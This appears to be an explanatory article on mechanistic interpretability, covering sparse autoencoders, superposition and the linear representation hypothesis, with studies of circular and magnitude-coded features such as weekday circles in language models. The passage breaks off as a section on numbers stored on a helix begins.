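# Curved features and features spread across layers in neural networks, and how to recover them

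## How do sparse autoencoders read a network, and what do they assume?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal states and weights. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the internal states of another, already trained network. An SAE rewrites each state as a sum of a few items from a large fixed dictionary. Researchers hope that each item stands for something a person could name, such as French text or the mention of a dog. Two kinds of structure fit this scheme badly. Some concepts lie along a curve or a surface inside the network, as the days of the week can when they are arranged in a circle. Some take shape over several layers, so no single layer contains the whole concept.

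### The transformer and its residual stream

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, a list of d numbers, where d is a few thousand in a mid-sized model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each made up of attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. For every token, it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, then brings in a weighted mix of information from those positions. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to map it into a wider space, applies a simple non-linear function to each coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d numbers. The coordinates of the wider space are the MLP's neurons.

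Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as follows, omitting a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

After ten layers, the vector therefore equals the original token vector plus ten attention outputs and ten MLP outputs. This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and after the last layer the network converts it into probabilities for the next token. In most work on SAEs, an activation is the value of this stream for one token at one layer, which is a point in d-dimensional space. Researchers also record activations at other sites, such as the output of one MLP.

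### Features as directions, and superposition

When a network represents the fact that a text is in French, that fact may not correspond to a single neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. In the residual stream, individual coordinates have no special status because no operation there acts on them one at a time. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing what the network computes.

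The usual view is that a feature, a property of the input that the network represents and can use later, corresponds to a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave this view its standard form, in which features with directions W₁, W₂ and so on, present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, produce the activation x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … Only the step from the strengths to the activation is linear, and the features themselves may be complicated functions of the text. This claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form it applies to all features, and in its weak form to some. Some of the evidence came from older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Another argument was that later layers need less computation to use a feature stored as a direction. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted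 sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in one step, whereas a feature in a non-linear format would generally need further layers to unpack it.

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network fits in more features by giving them directions that are only nearly orthogonal, which causes some interference between them.

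A small example shows the errors this causes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, place three unit-length directions in a plane, 120° apart, so that the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the feature exactly. If the first two features are present, each with strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the same rule identifies the right two features but gives each only half its true strength. If all three are present at that strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if no feature were present.

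Features can overlap less in spaces with more dimensions. In 16 dimensions, we can add to the 16 axes another 16 directions whose entries are all +¼ or −¼, with signs chosen so that the new directions are at right angles to each other. No two of the resulting 32 features overlap by more than ¼. When one is present at strength 1, every false reading is at most ¼, so a threshold of ½ removes them all. But when three are present at once, a false reading can reach ¾. In a thousand dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, and the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. So a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present on any one input.

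Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn superposition in training. They made the networks compress five synthetic features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The evidence for large language models is less direct, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition there as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are consistent with superposition but do not establish it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two orthogonal features are rotated 45° from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than dimensions.

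### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, then finding the directions is a problem with a history. Sparse coding, which researchers applied to natural images in the 1990s, learns a dictionary and a sparse code for each data point together. An SAE does the same with a network of one hidden layer. Write x for an activation as a row of d numbers. In the row notation that *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) also uses, with the encoder spelled out,

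z = ReLU(xW + b)

x̂ = zD

The matrix D is the dictionary. It has m rows, each a direction in activation space, and each row is one atom. There are more atoms than dimensions, commonly two to sixteen times as many and sometimes far more. The code z holds one coefficient per atom. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most coefficients can be exactly zero, and an atom is active on an input when its coefficient is not. Many versions also add a constant offset to the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise, on average over a large stock of activations,

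‖x − zD‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Atoms must keep length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every coefficient and doubling every atom, without making anything sparser.

Suppose an SAE has five atoms in four dimensions: the four axes a₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) to a₄ = (0, 0, 0, 1), and a₅ = (½, ½, ½, ½). The activation is 3a₁ + 2a₅ = (4, 1, 1, 1). An encoder that uses the atoms as its weights computes the dot products 4, 1, 1, 1 and 3.5. Adding biases of −1 for the axes and −1.5 for a₅ gives the code (3, 0, 0, 0, 2), from which the decoder reconstructs (4, 1, 1, 1) exactly. If a₁ means French and a₅ means a question, the code represents a French question.

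But 4a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ also equals (4, 1, 1, 1). Both codes rebuild the activation perfectly. The penalty is 5λ for the two-atom code and 7λ for the four-atom code, so the two-atom code has the lower loss. This preference for few atoms is an assumption about how networks store information, and it is built into the SAE rather than learned from the data.

Given 3a₁ alone, the encoder identifies the right atom but outputs a coefficient of 2 instead of 3, because its biases suited the earlier mixture. Classical sparse coding runs a new search for the best code on every input, while an SAE computes the code in a single pass. This makes the SAE fast enough for language models, but the code is sometimes worse. The L1 penalty also biases coefficients downward. For a single atom whose true coefficient is 3, the minimum of (3 − c)² + λc lies at c = 3 − λ/2, so the SAE's coefficient is too low even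 when it has found the right feature.

Much of the later design work concerns how to enforce sparsity without this shrinkage, or how to shape the dictionary:

- L1 SAEs use the penalty above. They are the original recipe and now serve mainly as a baseline.
- TopK SAEs drop the penalty, keep the k largest coefficients on each input and set the others to zero.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so that a complicated activation can use more than k atoms and a simple one fewer.
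- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each atom, pass larger values through unchanged, and penalise the number of active atoms instead of their size.
- Matryoshka SAEs train nested portions of the dictionary, each of which must rebuild the activation without help from the atoms after it.

The Matryoshka design is meant to reduce a failure called absorption. For example, a general atom for words that start with S doesn't activate on "short" because a more specific atom for "short" has taken over part of its direction, and training favors activating one atom over two. According to Shi and colleagues, on Google's Gemma 2 2B model the Matryoshka design cut a measure of absorption on first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 at equal sparsity, but lowered reconstruction quality by two percentage points.

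No SAE variant guarantees that an atom is one of the network's own features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. Enlarging the dictionary often splits one atom into several. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their atoms.

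### How SAEs became the standard tool

The method became popular in 2023 and 2024, for practical reasons as much as theoretical ones. Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), needed only unlabelled activations and far less computing power than training the model, and automated scoring rated their atoms as more interpretable than those of comparable methods. To interpret an atom, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share, or add its direction to an activation and watch the output. Researchers also hoped that a complete list of a model's features might let them guarantee that it would not deceive people, for instance.

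Researchers quickly scaled SAEs up. In 2024 they trained one with 16 million atoms on GPT-4 and another with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of those 34 million atoms were ever active. The Gemma Scope release made more than 400 trained SAEs public, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models.

In later tests, simple supervised methods have often detected labeled concepts better than SAE atoms do. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2026 control in which SAEs whose atoms barely moved from their random starting directions scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the atoms are the network's own units.

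### The other instruments

Much of the evidence about curved and distributed features comes from a few tools simpler than sparse autoencoders. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Researchers commonly plot activations along the first two or three of these directions to see what shape they form. A linear probe predicts a labelled property from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it.

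Two interventions address that question. In activation patching, researchers run the network on one input, replace all or part of an activation with the corresponding values recorded on another input, and measure how the output changes. In steering, they change an activation during a run to change the output. The simplest way is to add a vector, often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

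Variance explained, or R², measures how accurate a prediction or reconstruction is. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the thing predicted, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A probe can have a low R² even when the feature is stored well. Shi and colleagues store two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is independently 1 or 0. If each is present 5% of the time, a readout that sets negative values to zero reaches an R² of about 0.95 for both features, while the best linear readout stays at 0.5 however rare they become. An SAE can also raise its R² by reconstructing variation that the network may hardly use. One SAE in their survey spent 593 atoms on a cluster around a single high-variance direction, though scrambling that direction after the first token barely altered the model's output.

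### Three assumptions

Sparsity aside, an SAE takes three things for granted about the concepts it is meant to find.

Sparse autoencoders assume that each concept is one direction. An atom is a fixed row of D with a single coefficient, so only its strength can vary. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) states the assumption as a unique direction for every coherent concept, and cites successful probing and steering as support.

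Concepts add up. The reconstruction is a sum, and what one atom contributes to it does not depend on which others are active.

One layer is enough to see a concept. The SAE trains on activations from one place in the network. It has no access to the steps by which earlier layers built a feature, and a feature that persists through twenty layers will turn up in twenty separate dictionaries with nothing to link the copies. (Crosscoders, which share one code among several layers, are an attempt to repair this.)

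Probes and steering have worked for many concepts, which is good evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis. This is little evidence about concepts that nobody has probed, or for which a straight direction works only roughly. The hypothesis is also harder to refute than it looks because, as Elhage and colleagues concede, whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. A low training error doesn't show that the data has the shape an SAE assumes, since an SAE can reach a low error on data of the wrong shape. For example, four atoms pointing up, down, left and right in a plane can reconstruct every point of a circle in that plane exactly, with at most two active at once.

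## In what ways can a feature fail to be a single direction?

Researchers often call a feature "non-linear" if it is not a single direction with a varying strength. The term covers several different cases, and some cause more trouble than others.

On a colour wheel, the angle gives the hue and the distance from the centre gives the saturation. If a network stored colours this way, the activations would fill a disc in some plane. Linear tools could find the plane because it is flat and the same for every input, but no single direction in it would represent colour.

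The days of the week can lie on a circle in a plane. The angle alone determines the day, but the activations follow a closed curve, which needs at least two dimensions. A feature manifold is a curve or surface on which position encodes the value of a concept.

A network can also store several items along the same directions, with each item distinguished by the magnitude of its vector. In this magnitude-coded representation, no item has its own subspace.

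All of these can occur within one layer. A feature can also fail to be a single direction because several layers build or carry it together. This concerns where the feature is in the network, and it can happen whatever the feature's shape.

### Two senses of "linear"

Whether a circular feature contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on which version of the hypothesis is meant. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, which says that some features are represented as directions, from a strong form, which says that all or the vast majority are. Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form speculative. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title. That judgment applied to the strong form combined with the assumption that every direction has a meaning a person can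 understand. Smith was sceptical of the strong form by itself but did not call it wrong.

Smith's wording of the strong form, "vast majority", is wrong only if counterexamples turn out to be common. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shortens the strong form to "all", which a single counterexample refutes.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed a different reading in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that the definition in *Toy Models* had mixed up the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He would reserve "linear" for the mathematical behaviour, which has two parts. Features that are present together add up, and multiplying a feature's vector by a number changes how strongly the feature is present but not what it means.

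The scaling condition limits the shape a manifold can have. Scaling up a point on the manifold must increase its intensity without changing its meaning, so points with different meanings must lie at different angles from zero. A circle of weekdays centred on zero meets this condition, because doubling the strength of Tuesday doubles its distance from zero but keeps its angle the same. A curve with Friday farther out on the same ray as Tuesday doesn't meet it, because scaling Tuesday up would turn it into Friday.

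Olah argued that little existing work depends on features being one-dimensional. A probe for Tuesday alone can still find a direction, Tuesday's ray. But if features did not combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, researchers would have to revisit basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights. He was less sure whether to add a third condition, that a linear readout can recover a feature's intensity with little noise. Neighbouring points on a manifold are nearly parallel, so they are hard to separate with such a readout. A network might therefore bend the manifold through more dimensions than its shape needs, and variation that looks like noise in a PCA plot could be part of how the network represents the feature.

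Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) accept this usage in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, the study that prompted Olah's post. An earlier version was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They now call their circles linear because the circles lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. Other researchers still describe curved manifolds as lying outside the hypothesis. Both sides accept that the circles exist but disagree about whether to call them linear.

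### Irreducible features

Any two one-dimensional features become a two-dimensional one if we write their values side by side, so we need a test for when a feature really has several dimensions. Olah suggested looking for continuity. If a network's representation of "midnight on Tuesday" lies between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of one continuous feature rather than a set of separate ones.

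Engels and colleagues use a statistical test instead. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a list of numbers to each input in some set. The feature is active on the inputs in that set. They then ask whether rotating and shifting those numbers can split them into two parts, a and b, that have little to do with each other:

Rf + c = (a, b)

Here R is a rotation and c a constant shift. The feature is reducible if, for some choice of R and c, the probability distribution of (a, b) over the active inputs meets at least one of two conditions. It is separable if a and b are statistically independent:

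p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)

It is a mixture if, for some w between 0 and 1,

p(a, b) = w · p(a) · δ(b) + (1 − w) · q(a, b)

The symbol δ(b) means that b is exactly zero, so only a varies on a share w of the inputs. The symbol q describes the remaining inputs, and the two groups must not overlap. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it meet either condition.

Real activations rarely satisfy such equations exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define two measures of degree. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all the allowed splits:

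S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero if they are independent. A low index therefore means a nearly separable feature. The ε-mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fit into a thin band around zero in some direction:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The maximum runs over directions v and offsets c. The square root is the typical size of v·f + c, so ε sets the width of the band relative to the spread of the data. Engels and colleagues use ε = 0.1. A high index means the feature is close to a mixture.

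Suppose a network places seven equally frequent days at equal distances around a circle. However we rotate the axes, the two coordinates share at least about 1.95 bits of information, compared with the 2.81 bits needed to identify a day, so the separability index is far from zero. The mixture index is the largest fraction of days that lie close to a single line. A line can pass through two of the seven points, and the band around it at ε = 0.1 is too thin to include a third, so the index is 2/7, or about 0.29.

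A one-hot code for seven equally frequent dog breeds gives each breed its own coordinate, which is 1 when that breed is present and 0 otherwise. The poodle coordinate is zero on six of every seven inputs, so the mixture index is 6/7, or about 0.86. The breed feature splits into seven one-dimensional features that never occur together, and an SAE with one atom per breed would describe it well.

Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places named in a text as an example of a separable feature. If the two were independent, the separability index would be zero, and we could treat them as two directions without losing anything. For real places they are only roughly independent, because land is spread unevenly over the globe. For example, a place at 50° south is probably in South America.

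These cases also show limits of the definitions. Read literally, even the seven-day circle meets the mixture condition, since a line through any two days holds two-sevenths of the probability. The mixture index separates the cases better than the yes-or-no definition, because it is low for the circle and high for the dogs. The result also depends on the inputs, since the same circle would look like a straight line in texts that mentioned only Mondays and Tuesdays. The practical tests handle only two dimensions at a time, so Engels and colleagues apply them to pairs of principal components. On a cluster of activations for the days of the week, they measured a lower mixture index and a higher separability index than in typical clusters.

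With irreducible features as the units, Engels and colleagues restate the superposition hypothesis. An activation is a sum

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

in which each fᵢ is an irreducible feature with a few coordinates, and the matrix Vᵢ places those coordinates in activation space. As in the original, features far outnumber dimensions and few are present at once, but now whole subspaces must be nearly orthogonal. If we take any unit vector from one feature's subspace and any unit vector from another's, their dot product can be at most a small number δ in size. When every feature has one dimension, each matrix is a single column and the formula is the original one. In the general case the hypothesis is stricter than the original, because it also groups directions that belong together.

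### Sums of manifolds

The matrices Vᵢ fix a subspace for each feature but leave open what shape its values take there. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, add the shape. In their model, the additive mixture of manifolds, an activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Each mᵢ is a point on the manifold Mᵢ, and the map fᵢ places that manifold in activation space. The sum includes only the manifolds active on the input, which are a small share of the network's manifolds. Each manifold has an intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it, and lies in a flat subspace that may have more dimensions. A circle, for example, has intrinsic dimension one but lies in a two-dimensional subspace. Superposition occurs when the dimensions of all the subspaces add up to more than d, the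 dimension of the activation space.

The activation for "mardi" in a French text might be

x = cos(θ) · v₁ + sin(θ) · v₂ + s · w

where v₁ and v₂ span the plane of the week, θ is Tuesday's angle, w is the direction for French and s is its strength. The last term is a point on a ray, the simplest manifold in the model. If every manifold is a ray, every term is a number times a fixed direction, and the sum becomes x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … again. So the linear case is a special case of this one.

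The model requires features to combine by addition, but it doesn't include Olah's scaling condition, so two points of a manifold may lie on the same ray. Bhalla and colleagues use the model to prove results and do not claim that real networks fit it. They note that the word "manifold" is used partly by convention and partly in the hope that it applies, because nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

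### Storing items by size

The clearest evidence for a magnitude code comes from recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a single vector, its hidden state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained networks built from gated recurrent units (GRUs). Each coordinate of a GRU's hidden state has a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the new input enters.

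The networks read up to nine random tokens from an alphabet of 30, followed by a marker, and then had to repeat the tokens in order. While repeating them, the networks had only the hidden state and the token they had just produced. Networks with 48 to 1,024 coordinates all learned the task, and even the smallest got 95% of the sequences exactly right.

To see how a magnitude code could solve this task, take a state with two coordinates, in which token A is (1, 0) and token B is (0, 1). Let the scales for the first three positions be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence B, A, B then gives

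1 · (0, 1) + 0.1 · (1, 0) + 0.01 · (0, 1) = (0.1, 1.01)

The coordinate for B is the largest, so the network outputs B. It then receives B as its next input and subtracts 1 · (0, 1), which leaves (0.1, 0.01). The coordinate for A is now the largest, so the network outputs A and subtracts 0.1 · (1, 0). This leaves (0, 0.01), which gives the final B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network decodes the sequence by peeling off one token's contribution at a time.

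To change the middle token from A to B, we add 0.1 · (B − A), or (−0.1, 0.1), to the original state. This gives (0, 1.11), which decodes to B, B, B by the same peeling. No direction in the plane belongs to the second position, because the coordinate for B combines contributions from the first and third tokens in the original sequence, and from all three after the change. The state is still a sum of the stored tokens, but scaling a token changes its meaning. Multiplying a B in the first position by 0.1 gives a B in the second. A magnitude code therefore breaks Olah's scaling condition, which a circle satisfies.

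The scales have to shrink fast enough for each token to outweigh all the later ones. If each scale is γ times the one before, the later scales add up to less than γ/(1 − γ) times the current one. This factor is below 1 when γ is less than ½. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model with γ = 0.4, and it repeated the validation sequences perfectly in all five training runs.

To find out how the trained GRUs stored sequences, the researchers learned three interventions on the hidden state. In the first, they rotated the state, assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position, and replaced a position's coordinates with those from a run on another sequence. In the second, they did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The third tested the magnitude code. They learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position, given mainly by an exponential decay. To swap a token, they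 subtracted the old token's vector from the new one's, multiplied the result by the position's scale, and added it to the hidden state. The table shows how accurately the networks produced the intended sequence after each intervention.

| Size of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one position's subspace | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Replace subspaces for neighbouring pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
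| Add a scaled difference between tokens | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the scaled difference works. Their gates close gradually and all together as the sequence goes on, as a magnitude code requires. In the largest network, individual gates close sharply at different times, so each position has its own coordinates.

The scaled-difference intervention also works in the large networks, even though they have a linear subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that gates closing one after another resemble a decay closely enough for the intervention to succeed. The intervention's success alone therefore doesn't establish a magnitude code, and the argument for one depends on the failure of the linear interventions in small networks.

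To check whether that failure came from a poor search for subspaces, the researchers trained networks that did not receive their own output during the repetition. At size 64, these networks solved the task, and replacing the subspaces for pairs worked 95% of the time. A linear probe decoded the whole sequence from the state with 89% accuracy, compared with 1% for the ordinary networks of that size. The search can therefore find linear codes in small networks when they exist.

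The check also helps explain why the magnitude code appears. The code saves space because it needs only 30 directions, whereas there are 270 combinations of 30 tokens and nine positions. But space isn't the only factor, since networks of size 64 could fit a linear code when one was required. The magnitude code also depends on the feedback, which provides the information about what to subtract at each step.

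These results refute the claim that all features in all networks are directions, but they provide little evidence about the vast majority of features in a language model. An onion representation suits items that the network unpacks in a fixed order, and it would be a poor way to store facts that a model may need at any moment. Csordás and colleagues point out that large transformers also have to fit very many features into a comparatively small residual stream, but they did not test any transformers. Attention gives a transformer direct access to earlier tokens, so it at least does not need to pack a whole sequence into one vector. The September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues lists this GRU study as the only example of an onion representation.

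### What a claim of linearity has to specify

Such counterexamples don't refute the weak hypothesis, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues object that a claim no counterexample can refute is not a scientific hypothesis. They count 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, all but five of them since the start of 2023. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis as a reason to use linear tools, without testing whether it holds for the feature and layer they study.

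They propose making the claim about one feature at a time and naming the model, layer, feature and dataset. Changing any of these can reverse the answer. For example, GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reached 75% accuracy on analogies like "man is to king as woman is to queen", but less than 30% on a larger set.

Whether a network appears to store information linearly can depend on which features the probes are trained to detect. In a 2023 experiment recounted in the survey, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small transformer that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes for black and white discs reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player to move and those of the opponent, reached 99% at the fourth layer. The first result alone could have suggested that the network stores the board in a non-linear form.

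These descriptions differ because a disc's colour depends on the product of two numbers. The first is +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and the second is +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when the product is +1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of the two numbers equals their product. So the same activations are linear for "mine" and "yours" but non-linear for black and white, although someone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions.

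Lee and colleagues formally define a feature y as linearly represented at a layer if some matrix W and offset b can predict it as Wx + b, where x is the layer's activation. The average error of this prediction must be no larger than a stated tolerance on a stated dataset. The claim that the network uses this representation needs separate support from an intervention that changes the output in the expected way.

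Under this definition, the result for the circle of days depends on how we write y. If y is the pair (cos θ, sin θ), a linear readout recovers it exactly. If y is the name of the day, seven linear scores, one per day, can also identify it every time, because each day lies furthest out in its own direction. But if y is the number of the day, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, the best linear readout reaches an R² of only about 0.66, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale.

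## Which concepts have been found on circles and helices?

The best-studied curved features in language models represent days of the week, months of the year and whole numbers. Researchers found each shape in the activations, then altered it while the model was running to see whether the output changed as predicted. They knew to look for circles because much smaller networks had already learned them.

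### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 gives 2. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that when small transformers trained on such sums learned to place the numbers on a circle, they also solved sums they had not seen in training. A year later, Nanda and colleagues described how a one-layer transformer can use the circle to add, and Zhong and colleagues named the method the clock.

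With 12 numbers on the circle, each step is 30°, so 8 lies at 240° and 6 at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

The network stores each point by its coordinates, cos x and sin x, so it has to work out the coordinates of the sum from those of the inputs:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

Every term multiplies a number from one input by a number from the other, so the step needs a non-linear part of the network. Zhong and colleagues found networks that used another method, which they called the pizza. These networks add the two points on the circle as vectors. This gives a vector at half the sum of their angles, and the MLP then doubles that angle.

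*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a causal test on small models trained on modular addition and subtraction. The researchers rebuilt the MLP activations from only five periodic components to see whether the models could still solve the problems, and also removed only those five to see whether performance collapsed. They concluded that the models that had learned the task rely on this compact periodic structure.

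All these networks trained on arithmetic alone, which left open whether a model trained on ordinary text would form circles too.

### Finding the days and months

Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for such shapes without choosing the concepts in advance, starting from the atoms of SAEs. They expected an SAE to learn many atoms around a circle. Two atoms could span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active to rebuild its points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. With many atoms, neighbouring ones would point in similar directions, so grouping atoms by cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors scaled to length one) should put all the atoms of one circle into one cluster.

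For each cluster of SAE atoms, the researchers ran activations through the SAE with every atom outside the cluster set to zero, then used PCA to examine the partial reconstructions. On synthetic data with two circles in separate planes, this recovered both circles almost exactly.

About 25,000 atoms from layer 7 of GPT-2 were sorted into 1,000 clusters, and roughly half of the clusters were inspected by eye. Three showed clear circles, with the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century in calendar order. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was present, which changed the radius, so the shape was closer to a cone.

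The researchers then checked whether their statistical tests for irreducible features would have picked out the same clusters. They multiplied the separability index by one minus the mixture index and ranked all 1,000 clusters by the result. The cluster for days ranked 9th, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th. Another way of combining the two indices moved the months down to 105th. The scores can therefore narrow a search, but someone still has to work out what the high-scoring clusters represent.

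In Mistral 7B, the same approach gave about 2,700 clusters at layer 8, and the researchers inspected around 2,000 of them. The days and months again lay on circles. The word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. The researchers found no other cluster that was obviously interpretable and clearly irreducible.

They could not explain why they found so few. They may have failed to recognise what some high-scoring clusters meant, or the clustering may have missed features. Most multi-dimensional features may also need more than two dimensions, which their tests could not handle. Or there may not be many to find. The search is therefore only weak evidence of how common such features are.

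### Changing the day inside the model

To see whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts that require calendar arithmetic, such as "Two days from Monday is". Pairing seven days with seven durations gave 49 prompts, and pairing 12 months with 12 durations gave 144. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than every other day or month.

| Model | Days | Months |
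|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 could not do the task even though it has both circles. Mistral and Llama did far better, but failed at the same sums when the prompt used plain numbers, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

The researchers then changed the starting day in the activation at that day's token. They first reduced the activations x to their five main principal components with a matrix W. Next they fitted a linear map P, the circular probe, from those five numbers to two, so that day α landed as close as possible to

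circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

To change the day to α′, they replaced the activation with

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄)

Here x̄ is the average activation over all prompts, and P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, turns a point in the plane back into five components. The new activation is the average activation moved to the new day's point on the circle. None of it is copied from a run on the new day, and it differs between prompts only in the plane of the circle. If the model then answers as though the prompt had named the new day, the position on the circle was enough to change the answer.

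The researchers measured success by subtracting the new answer's logit from the original answer's. A logit is the score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. In early layers, setting the point on the circle worked almost as well as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the new day. It usually worked better than copying only the top five principal components, but that comparison favours the circle, because copying the components left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the rest could still contain the old day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

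They also moved the activation to points off the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried radii from 0 to 2 and 100 different angles, and recorded which day the model then predicted. They concluded that the model uses the angle to determine the day. This fits Olah's scaling condition, which says that changing the distance from zero should not change the meaning.

The probe in these experiments came from the task prompts, while the SAE clusters came from general text. The researchers therefore also fitted a circular probe within the plane that clustering had found in layer 8 of Mistral, and repeated the intervention. At layer 8, this probe gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe, where a lower value means a stronger effect. When they applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the ordinary one stopped working, with a difference of 0.03, while the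 one from the SAE plane reached −2.32. The SAE plane may therefore be closer to what the model uses, although this is a single comparison on one task.

The seven days alone form the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. To look for intermediate points, the researchers projected Mistral's layer 30 activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" onto the plane containing the days. The "very early" version of each day moved toward the day before, and the "very late" version toward the day after. This supports a continuous representation of time, but the researchers did not intervene on the intermediate points.

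The researchers also found a circle for the answer at the last token in layer 25 of Mistral, after subtracting everything that the starting day and the duration could separately explain. They suggested that the model might compute the answer in its late MLPs by a clock or pizza method. The interventions on the starting day did not test this, since they show only that the model reads that day from its circle, not how it then computes the answer.

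### Numbers on a helix

Whole numbers keep increasing, but their last digits repeat in a cycle, as weekdays do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for both kinds of structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open models that read small whole numbers as single tokens. The models correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

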